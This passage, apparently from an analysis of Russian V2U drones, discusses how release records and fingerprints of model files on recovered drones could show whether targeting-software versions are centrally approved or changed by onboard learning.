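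Release records would be the best evidence for deciding between the two readings. For each version, they would show the test results, the person who approved it and the units that received it. Records of rejected versions would be especially useful, because an approval process that never rejects anything may be a formality. The test results should include how often each model mistakes civilian vehicles for targets. Investigators could then check whether the armed forces can match each strike in a sample of disputed strikes to a software version.

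Russia is unlikely to release such records, but recovered drones can supply some of the evidence. Specialists could calculate a fingerprint of the model file on each one. If fifty V2Us from the same month carried only two models, someone was probably controlling the releases. Thirty models would point to dispersed workshops or to learning on board. Specialists could tell these two explanations apart by looking for training software on the drone and checking whether it had changed the model file after takeoff.
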